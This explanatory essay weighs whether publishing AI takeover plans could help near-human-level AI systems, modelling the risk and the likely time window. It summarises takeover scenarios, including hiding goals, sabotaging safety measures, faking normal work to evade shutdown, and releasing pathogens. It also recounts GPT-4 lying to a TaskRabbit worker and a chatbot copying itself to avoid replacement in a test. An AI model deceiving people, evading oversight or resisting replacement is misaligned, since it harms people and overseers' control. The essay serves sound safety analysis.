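# Could published takeover plans help AI systems that are only near human level?

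## The dispute over publishing takeover plans

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over people against their will. None has happened, but researchers, forecasters and fiction writers have described many takeover plans, meaning steps by which AI systems could achieve one. Companies train AI models on text from the public internet, so future models may learn from a plan posted today. Some people conclude that nobody should publish takeover plans. The usual answer is that any AI able to take over the world could think of the plan by itself.

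For years, a few hundred people argued on specialist forums about whether to publish takeover plans. By September 2026, general news outlets were outlining how AI could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths, in which people turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traced the alarm largely to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Franzen reported that Anthropic's chief executive wrote, days after the resignation, that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

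A researcher who has thought of a concrete takeover plan and has not seen it in print has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets other people check whether the plan would work and prepare defences, but it also puts the plan where AI models can learn it. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the alternative of keeping a new threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) off the public internet and sending it privately to the few people who could act on it.

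A separate worry is that published takeover plans could give ideas to malicious or careless people. In *How not to write the cookbook of doom*, a question on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who planned to study which AI capabilities contribute to which risks asked how to describe the steps of a takeover without doing this. One reply saw no way except to limit the description to a small, vetted audience, and doubted that anyone suitable existed. The dispute over AI systems reading the plans is different, because a developer may train a model on nearly everything on the web, however obscure.

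### What the published plans look like

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), often known as "Clippy", is about an experimental model that breaks out of its training environment overnight, exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on computing power. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a fictional model, U3, that hides its goals from its developer, sabotages safety measures, starts a war between major powers with fabricated intelligence and then releases engineered pathogens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the path to superhuman AI in dated instalments, and includes a system whose goals turn out to differ from those its developer wrote down.

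These writers want readers to take the possibility seriously and to argue about the details. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the forecast's five authors complained that many people talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A concrete scenario gives critics specific claims to dispute. Later scenarios include the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which describes a race between rival systems in some 6,000 words.

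Objections to publishing takeover plans are just as easy to find. *Jacob Watts's Shortform*, a set of brief LessWrong notes, says that writing up specific scenarios of AI going wrong is probably net negative, because the most advanced models train on internet text. The note accepts that the stories are worth thinking about but asks for more care about where they end up.

### How public text becomes training data

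A language model begins as a very large collection of adjustable numbers that produce gibberish. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program has the model predict the next word fragment across huge amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles of argument and how stories tend to go.

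Much of the training text comes from the web. Developers collect it with crawlers, which are programs that copy page after page, or take it from archives that others have crawled. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* describes this as mass scraping and warns that models can memorise sensitive passages and reproduce them later. Word-for-word recall is the extreme case. More often, a text slightly changes the model's predictions, and that change blends with the changes from every other text on the subject.

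People also republish and summarize popular texts. Clymer's story appeared on LessWrong. The Cognitive Revolution then released an AI-narrated version as a podcast episode, *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, and an online bibliography includes an AI-written plot summary. Taking down the original would not remove these other versions.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* divides post-training, the stage after pretraining, into two parts. In one, researchers reward answers that fit the values they want, such as honesty. In the other, the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the strategies that succeed. A model can also encounter a plan in context, meaning while it works, if it runs a web search and reads the results. Developers can remove chosen material before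 pretraining (data filtering), and several groups have tested how much a model then fails to learn.

### Supplying an idea and supplying a motive

Text could make an AI system better able to do something harmful by supplying a plan or fact that the system lacked. This is called the idea effect. Text could also make a system more inclined to do something harmful by shaping how it expects AI to behave, which is called the motive effect. People who say that writers are "giving AI ideas" often mean the motive effect.

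Branwen's story contains a fictional case of each. The model, HQU, reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to *being* Clippy. Because the imagined reward for being Clippy is enormous, even that small probability begins to influence its choices, and each Clippy-like choice becomes further evidence that it is Clippy. The web page supplies the motive, but the means come from millions of programming examples and security papers. HQU recognises a standard attack from them and uses it to break into a badly written website. In the story, censoring every tale about rogue AI would have left HQU's technical knowledge unchanged.

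Most of the public argument has concerned motives. Alex Turner's essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data* discusses at length the worry that training on text about misaligned AI could make models misaligned, and there is now some evidence for it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed misaligned behaviour in its models mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, quotes the company's explanation that, in situations post-training had not covered, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI assistant would act.

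The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, doubts that this matters much. Its staff discuss an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing it as well behaved, and another on documents describing it as a habitual reward hacker, a model that gets good marks by exploiting flaws in the marking. The second version reward-hacked more. But the researchers added the documents through fine-tuning, which made them far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, and every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the tendency. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, some researchers dismiss the motive effect, some favour low-effort precautions, and others, including Turner, expect a major problem.

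The idea effect needs separate treatment because the remedies for bad stories do not carry over to it. Anthropic prefers to counter bad stories with more training on stories in which an AI acts ethically. That may change what a model is inclined to do, but it seems unlikely to remove a working method from what the model knows.

Novelty also matters more for plans than for motives. A commenter under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data* argued that people should have kept quiet about misaligned AI only if human writing were otherwise safe to train on, and that even then *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already made the theme public. This is a strong point about motives, since one more story about a sinister computer adds little to the many that exist. But the first text to describe a new takeover plan could make a real difference.

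*Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, an author's summary of their own paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, draws a similar distinction between two arguments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The argument from counter-productivity is that a misaligned AGI could use published work on control to defeat that control. This is an idea effect, but the dangerous text is the defenders' plan rather than the attacker's. The argument from suspicion is that open discussion of control could make humanity look threatening to an AGI. This is close to the motive effect, but it works through what the system believes about people. The author defends both arguments but considers it unresolved whether researchers should stop discussing control.

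Whether a published plan could help a near-human-level system is a question about the idea effect. Such a system can do much skilled human work but does not devise strategy far better than capable people do. A system with no inclination to take over would have little use for the plan, so the question is about systems that already have that inclination, whatever its source.

### The "would devise it anyway" argument

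The best-known recent statement of the usual answer is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. The supplement's entry *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* first argues that an AI that turns dangerous when people voice concern about it is badly designed, and that its builder is at fault, because somebody on the internet will always say things the developer wishes they hadn't. As proof of poor workmanship, the entry cites a motive effect in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Version 3 declared itself "MechaHitler", and version 4 did the same after reading the posts about that episode.

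The entry also argues that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that "resources are useful" and that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The second phrase refers to a stock example in the field, in which a robot whose only task is to bring coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off. The entry concludes that silence would therefore do almost nothing about the dangers of superintelligence, while leaving people less able to understand their situation and respond.

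This argument is persuasive against silence on the whole subject. The two ideas it names, gaining resources and avoiding being turned off, are so general that almost any capable planner would think of them, since they make nearly every goal easier to reach. A takeover plan that a researcher might hesitate to publish is much more specific. It might depend on one neglected weakness in how a certain institution works, or on doing two familiar things in an unfamiliar order. A system's ability to see that resources are useful is weak evidence about whether it would find such a plan.

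The entry's conclusion is also about superintelligence, where the step from general to particular is fairly safe because a system that plans far better than any person should find any plan a person found, or a better one. To cover every dangerous system, the argument must also assume that no AI becomes able to carry out a takeover before it can invent the plans people have published. The supplement's entry gives no reason to believe this about near-human-level systems.

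### An exchange from 2022

The same answer, and the beginnings of a reply, appeared in 2022 in the comments under an essay on how private researchers should keep their work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The essay offered the reassurance that hardly anyone reads most research. One commenter replied that an AI in training does have time to read everything, but still expected alignment writing in the training data to do good on the whole. It would make models more useful for alignment research, the commenter thought, with some risk that they would also learn about deception.

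Another participant thought that choosing which text to train on would make very little difference, even if keeping text out of training were easy. Against the idea effect, the participant argued that a system capable of taking over the world would generate the ideas itself, and against the motive effect, that a system strongly motivated to take over would not change its mind because of a small amount of training text.

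A commenter replied that text might matter more at intermediate stages, when an AI is clever enough to reflect on its values and tamper with its own training but not clever enough to see immediately everything that could go wrong. The concern was that a system might mishandle its own values, not that it might read published takeover plans. It might reach a wrong conclusion about what it values and then make the mistake permanent by steering its training or designing a successor with the wrong goals. Or it might create subordinate agents without understanding the pitfalls and lose control to one that pursues a flawed measure of success. These failures come from knowing too little, so more reading might even make such a system safer. This commenter, too, called the contents of the training set a minor concern, even in these cases.

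Another commenter in the thread listed texts that might matter, including descriptions of tricks for evading safety measures, and asked whether including such texts in training data could bring about models that threaten human survival some months sooner. The argument that a sufficiently advanced system would work out the same ideas eventually doesn't settle this question, because the months before it does could be the dangerous ones.

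### The reply in five premises

The added risk from publication is the chance that a takeover plan succeeds if the text is public, minus the chance if it isn't. For a given system, let *d* be the chance that it reaches the text's idea without having read it. Let *r* be the chance that the published text gives the idea to a system that would otherwise have missed it. Let *s₁* be the system's chance of success with the idea and *s₀* its chance without it.

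If the text stays private, the system has the idea with probability *d*. If the text is public, it has the idea with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. Assuming that the idea is equally useful wherever it came from, the difference in the chance of success is:

added risk = (1 − *d*) × *r* × (*s₁* − *s₀*)

If the "would devise it anyway" argument is right, *d* is practically 1 and the product is almost zero. But the added risk depends heavily on how close *d* is to 1. If, purely for illustration, *r* is one half and the idea raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, the added risk is 1 in 2,000 when *d* is 0.99 and 1 in 40 when *d* is 0.5. A system too weak to carry out the plan also adds very little risk, because its *s₁* and *s₀* are both close to zero.

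Someone who wants to withhold a plan on these grounds has to defend five premises. The first two concern *d*, the third concerns *s₁* − *s₀* and the fourth concerns *r*. The fifth is not part of the formula, because it compares the risk avoided by withholding the plan with the benefits lost.

1. There is a window: a period in which systems could carry out a takeover plan but would probably not invent it. If strategic invention arrives together with the ability to act, or earlier, the window never opens.
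2. Systems in the window would not reach the idea in the conditions they work under. A model that would find a plan given weeks of undisturbed thought might not find it while people read its reasoning and decide what it works on.
3. Having the idea would raise their chance of success. It might not, if the hard part lies in the execution or if defenders already expect the move.
4. Published text would deliver the idea. The model has to learn it in training or come across it in context, and then bring it to mind when it is of use.
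5. Withholding works well enough to justify its cost. Another writer may publish the same plan next month, and in the meantime the people who could have prepared for it have not heard of it.

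## Systems that could carry out a plan before they could invent one

Whether a published takeover plan could help a near-human-level system depends on three abilities: carrying out a plan, recognising a good one, and inventing one.

### Why the three abilities come apart

A club chess player can carry out a prepared opening without being able to invent it. The player memorises a dozen moves that a grandmaster worked out, plays them and reaches a strong position. The player can also learn from the grandmaster's notes why the moves are good, but might not have found them in years of trying. Following the notes requires understanding one sequence of moves, while inventing the opening requires picking that sequence out of all the others that look reasonable. With three reasonable moves at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 possible sequences, even before counting the opponent's replies.

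AI models are also uneven because of how they are trained. Much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which they practise on problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Nobody can score a takeover plan by trying it out, so a model can get plenty of practice at individual steps, such as writing software or finding security flaws, but very little at working out which steps would add up to a takeover.

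The internet holds many takeover plans, most of which would probably fail, so a system gains little from reading them unless it can recognize the good ones. Models are still weak at judging arguments. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had them score philosophical arguments. But plans posted on forums often come with votes, objections and corrections from people who know the subject, and these can help a model learn which plans are better.

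The window for any given plan therefore opens only once systems can also tell that the plan is worth carrying out. It never opens for a plan to release an engineered pathogen, as in Clymer's story, because the idea is old and the laboratory work is the hard part. The window would be widest for a plan with an unusual idea and fairly ordinary steps.

### Danger from numbers, speed and access

This matters only if systems without superhuman strategy are strong enough to take over. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that they are. He asks whether AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if they coordinated, and sets aside why they would want to.

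Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. Adapting figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run several hundred million copies at once for a year. Karnofsky points out that this would be more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

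These figures come from assumptions about a hypothetical system of around 2036, but the argument depends only on the ratio between the two costs being large.

The population could also grow much faster than a human one. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more hardware, and they can research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies. They would also start with a lot of access, because companies would already be using them throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and military equipment.

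Karnofsky outlines a takeover plan in an appendix on a public web page. He accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AI systems to overcome this. They might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or fake the signs of normal work while using a company's machines for their own ends. Once they had a secure base, they could build up strength until people hesitated to attack it.

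Karnofsky makes a good case that a takeover would not require superhuman strategy. But he imagines systems with human-like planning abilities, which might well think of the published plans themselves. For a published plan to help, either the system must be more uneven than his, better at carrying out work than at strategy, or the plan must be one that most capable people would miss. A system that matches a capable person will not necessarily think of everything that someone else has thought of.

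The large numbers also count against the window. If each copy has a probability *p* of reaching an idea, and the copies think independently, the probability that at least one of *n* copies reaches it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each copy of a model independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an idea, at least one of a thousand copies would find it about 63% of the time. Several hundred million copies would almost certainly find an idea even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance. But copies of one model are far from independent, because they had the same training and tend to overlook the same things. They would also have to spend time looking for takeover plans and share what they found, which monitoring could make difficult. Even so, a vast population of free, cooperating AI systems would be unlikely to need a published plan.

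A published plan would be more useful to a few copies than to millions. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level systems, and a single system might copy itself onto servers it has broken into, recruit a few allies and earn the money to grow. It would have to choose its first moves before it had millions of copies to help it think. If published text makes a difference anywhere in Karnofsky's account, it is probably at this stage. Research on containing untrusted AI usually assumes early systems with limited strategic ability.

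### The view that only a superior strategist is dangerous

If a system had to plan better than people to be dangerous at all, there would never be a period when AI could carry out a takeover plan but not invent one. Karnofsky summarises an influential picture of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a hypothetical AI with "cognitive superpowers" comes up with better plans than people could imagine and avoids any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop.

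Cotra's account of a takeover also involves a gifted planner. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks. Alex learns to make creative plans for long-term goals because Magma tries hard to teach it this skill, knowing that it will increase Alex's impact on the world. She assumes Magma's models end up far more capable than people, at least collectively, and can reach ambitious goals in ways people can't anticipate.

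Magma's motive is a good reason to expect this stage to be short. Inventiveness is valuable, so developers will not be content for long with a model that only carries out other people's ideas. But Cotra chose a sudden jump to a single very capable model partly because it made her argument easier to explain. She thought slower progress, with different models specialising in different work, was more likely. That would make a period in which AI systems are excellent at carrying out plans but mediocre at strategy more plausible.

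Cotra has since linked the power to defeat humanity to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She expects the systems that emerge from this loop to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Weaker systems might still win with difficulty, and a good plan would help those systems most.

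The chess example suggests a more direct argument against there being such a window. Once the opponent makes a move that isn't in the prepared opening, the club player has to rely on their own judgement. People would respond to a takeover attempt too, and some of them would have read the same plan. If the system had to keep devising new strategy in response, it could hardly succeed unless it was inventive enough to have written the plan itself.

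The view that danger requires superior strategy is convincing for plans that unfold over months against alert opponents. It is less convincing for a plan that depends mainly on one unusual idea and that people notice too late to respond. Many plans, perhaps most, therefore require a system capable of inventing them, but some do not.

In a 2025 comment under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data*, a user called Raemon guessed that the contents of training text would matter most for the first couple of generations of "just barely superintelligent" AI. Raemon did not expect the text to be the deciding factor once AI had improved itself many times over, because the systems would rediscover the same things as they became more competent. The comment was mainly about the motive effect. In a later reply, Raemon added that deception by AI of less than human intelligence did not matter very much. Raemon's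 view supports a limited period in which text matters, but places it at or just above the top of the near-human range.

Another commenter, David James, asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception even if developers removed every trace of it from the training data. It probably couldn't do so indefinitely, but to reduce the idea effect, a model only has to stay ignorant of a plan for as long as the window lasts.

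### How long the window might last

METR's measure of AI progress can put rough numbers on this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person two hours has a time horizon of two hours.

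METR (2026) found that the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

Suppose that a similar scale applies to strategy, and that a system's horizon for inventing plans is *k* times shorter than its horizon for carrying them out. With a *k* of 8, a system that could carry out 80-hour plans could invent only the kind of plan that sits at 10 hours on the scale. When systems first become able to carry out a particular plan, their horizon for invention is still *k* times too short. It has to double log₂(*k*) times to catch up. If it doubles every 3.6 months:

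length of the window in months = 3.6 × log₂(*k*)

A *k* of 8 gives a window of three doublings, or about 11 months, and a *k* of 64 gives six doublings, or about 22 months. If *k* is 1, the two abilities arrive together and there is no window. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *k* for strategy and it would differ from plan to plan.

The formula uses the doubling time for invention, because invention has to catch up with execution. METR's figure comes mainly from software tasks, and strategic invention could improve faster or more slowly. The table shows how the result changes if the doubling time is METR's current figure, half that figure, or the older figure of seven months.

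| Lag of invention (*k*) | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 5 months | 11 months | 21 months |
| 64 | 11 months | 22 months | 42 months |

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can be this uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared AI performance on everyday research work at AI companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

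Naam compared tidy test problems with messy real work, so his ratios are not values of *k*. They do show that a model's time horizon can differ by a factor of more than 30 between two kinds of work in the same field. If strategy lagged by a factor of 33, the window would last about 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam also found that the task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If invention resembles messy work in this respect, the window would be longer. Still, Naam points out that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take roughly two years at 3.6 months each.

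Progress could also accelerate again. In a January 2026 note, METR gave a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that could match people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. METR later spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. After that study, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there was a somewhat under 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027. If it arrived then, near-human-level systems might be the most capable ones for only another year or so.

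A window of a few months could still include several models. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. At that pace, a five-month window would cover three or four models from one company, and each could run as many copies.

The added risk from publication would also fade gradually after the window closed. By definition, systems would then probably invent the plan themselves, but "probably" could mean a chance only slightly above one half, and a published text could still raise that chance substantially. It would take more time for systems to become nearly certain to invent the plan unaided.

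Slowing AI development could lengthen the period in which systems can carry out a takeover plan but not invent one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If companies paused during this period, it would continue for as long as the pause lasted. People would have more time to prepare defences, but the most capable systems would also stay longer at the level where a published plan could help them.

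## How inventive present AI systems are as strategists

Some people suspect that language models' thinking stays close to the human writing they learn from. In 2025, a LessWrong user argued that a model deciding whether to be a communist would probably rely on what people have written for and against communism. The user was fairly confident that writing about AI takeover should likewise strongly influence a model's decision on whether to attempt one. With less confidence, the user added that a model's knowledge is more like learning to play a character who does something than like learning to do it. Models might therefore become powerful in other ways while their thinking about takeover stayed within the traditional ideas, flaws included.

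This claim is mainly about whether a model would want to attempt a takeover. But a model that could not think beyond human arguments about whether to seize power would probably also struggle to think beyond human ideas about how to do it. Such a model would have a low chance, *d*, of coming up with a given unfamiliar plan unaided.

Another user replied that an AI attempting a takeover because of its training text would probably be playing a shallow role. The user thought it would be a nuisance but not a catastrophe, because it would not invent new ways of disempowering people or put its full ability into the task. The user was more afraid of an AI that sought power because power helps with almost any goal, since that AI would really be trying.

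The reply is reassuring only if the role-playing AI has no workable plan to copy. An AI that only imitates takeover stories depends on the plans in them, so publishing a workable plan would make it more dangerous. For an AI that is really trying to take over, the value of a published plan depends on how inventive the AI is.

### Problems with no published answer

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of the conjecture, because no model can have read the answers. Early in 2026, the evidence seemed to support it. In Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" to problems unlike those already solved. She and ten colleagues had just launched First Proof, ten research problems that they had solved but not published. They encrypted their solutions and gave AI companies about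 a week to solve the problems. Researchers could measure *d* for a takeover plan in the same way, by keeping the plan private, asking models for plans, and counting how many contain the idea.

Williams's assessment was soon out of date. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the core technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

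djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, djbinder counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during this wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

A system could solve famous problems without having many new ideas. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorted AI's mathematical results up to August into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques to problems where human experts had not used them. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so counterexamples do not explain the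 results after August.

Many of the mathematical results may come from using known techniques in new ways, but that kind of inventiveness could be enough to make a takeover plan from familiar steps. If models can find new combinations in mathematics, it is not very reassuring that each step in such a plan comes from human writing.

Some mathematicians also think AI systems do more than recombine existing ideas. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a conjecture about sets of whole numbers, judged that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to a problem in the same area was from "The Book", Paul Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes it for granted that OpenAI's October papers are full of clever new ideas, and in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood those ideas could do all sorts of new things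 with them.

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, was less impressed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He says in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that mathematicians learned almost nothing from it, and he compares the method to strip-mining. The first version was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Tao's complaint matters much less for takeover plans, which only have to work, than it does for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true.

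Inventive AI systems can still miss most specific ideas. OpenAI posed 4,000 problems to its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and they solved about 9%. The effort was modest, since Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model worked mostly from a single prompt and used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution. If someone had been keeping the solution to one of those 4,000 problems secret, the model would probably not have found it in that exercise.

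For takeover plans, 9% is probably too low an estimate of *d*. Experts had failed for decades to solve many of the mathematical problems, whereas one researcher may think of a takeover plan in an afternoon. OpenAI has not released data on the failures, so outsiders can't tell how many of those problems could have been solved with more effort. An AI seeking power also doesn't need to find the researcher's plan if it can find another that works as well.

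### When nobody can check the answer

Mathematics gives clear feedback, unlike planning against people. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one in 3,000 independent attempts. A proof checker can then pick out the correct one.

Suppose that a model writes 3,000 takeover plans, three of which would work. It can't try them out, so it has to judge which ones would work. If it judges good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time, it will approve about three good plans and 300 bad ones. A plan picked at random from those it approves has less than a 1% chance of working. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a model could produce good plans and still be a poor strategist.

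Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI's advantage shrinks as a field moves from deduction towards experiment. AI has produced a rush of results in theoretical computer science, which is purely deductive, as it has in mathematics. Its results in physics are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (fragments of text) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity, though this is weak evidence because physicists have not found one either. Still, takeover plans are far from pure deduction, because their success depends on how people react.

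A mathematician's work also includes coming up with ideas for theorems, not just solving stated problems. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author only about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do hours of work in minutes. It is good at some parts of the job and still bad at others. A strategist similarly has to decide which obstacles to tackle without being given a list.

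Neither AI systems nor the people who write takeover plans can test them, so a model with unreliable judgement may be no worse off than the people whose plans it might read. The useful comparison is between a model's judgement and that of capable people, and direct measurements exist for one part of strategy.

### Forecasting against human experts

A strategist has to predict what people, companies and governments will do. Forecasting tournaments test this ability by asking for probabilities of future events and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

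The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest between bots and people from January to April 2026. The 173 bots, many of them built by outside developers, answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten of the platform's professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then combined the leading bots' forecasts and, separately, the professionals' forecasts, and compared the two. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03.

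As a team, the bots had almost caught up with the professionals, but nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best bot alone, while much larger teams did worse because the additional bots were weaker. If this holds for planning, a large population of AI systems will have more ideas than a single system but won't necessarily be better at choosing among them.

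A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do on new questions.

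The test may also be weak evidence of strategic ability. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected that the questions differ from the ones its clients ask. Its examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but its point is a good one. No such data exist on how governments respond to an AI takeover.

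For questions from prediction markets, the benchmark also gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to compare, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore do very well by staying near a price that a crowd of people worked out, but it would have no such price to consult when planning a takeover.

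The survey *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that bots forecast better than the general public but worse than the best people. Their judgement about ordinary events is now close to that of experts, which doesn't support the idea that models are inventive in mathematics but helpless with human affairs. But forecasters receive a question and estimate a probability, whereas a strategist has to think of the options first. People also designed much of the method behind the top AI forecasts. Cassi's developers, for example, built the procedure its system uses to break a question into smaller ones, search for news and combine several models' estimates.

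### Who supplied the idea

When a model does something alarming in a test, the researchers may have given it the idea. In the best-known case, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 used the website TaskRabbit to get a human worker's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told this story on television as a sign of what AI could invent.

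The idea of hiring someone came from the researchers at the Alignment Research Center who tested GPT-4. The essay, which also appeared in Nautilus, quotes the center's transcript. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to create an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, gave it a false name and a credit card, and operated the website for it. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

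GPT-4 came up with the excuse about eyesight itself, although Gefter argues that it came from the training text. The internet has many complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor vision, which makes this a likely reason for a person to need help. Gefter's explanation fits the conjecture that models stay close to human writing. The worker accepted the excuse, so a model can deceive somebody with an unoriginal idea if it uses it at the right moment.

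Gefter finds the same problem in a story about self-preservation. In 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was to be replaced and copied itself to another server. Gefter links this to an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, then showed it a company email that announced the replacement and explained how it might copy itself. Hinton told her that he had relied on a passage in an Anthropic report. In the Apollo test, at least, the chatbot got the method from the email and much of its motive from the instructions.

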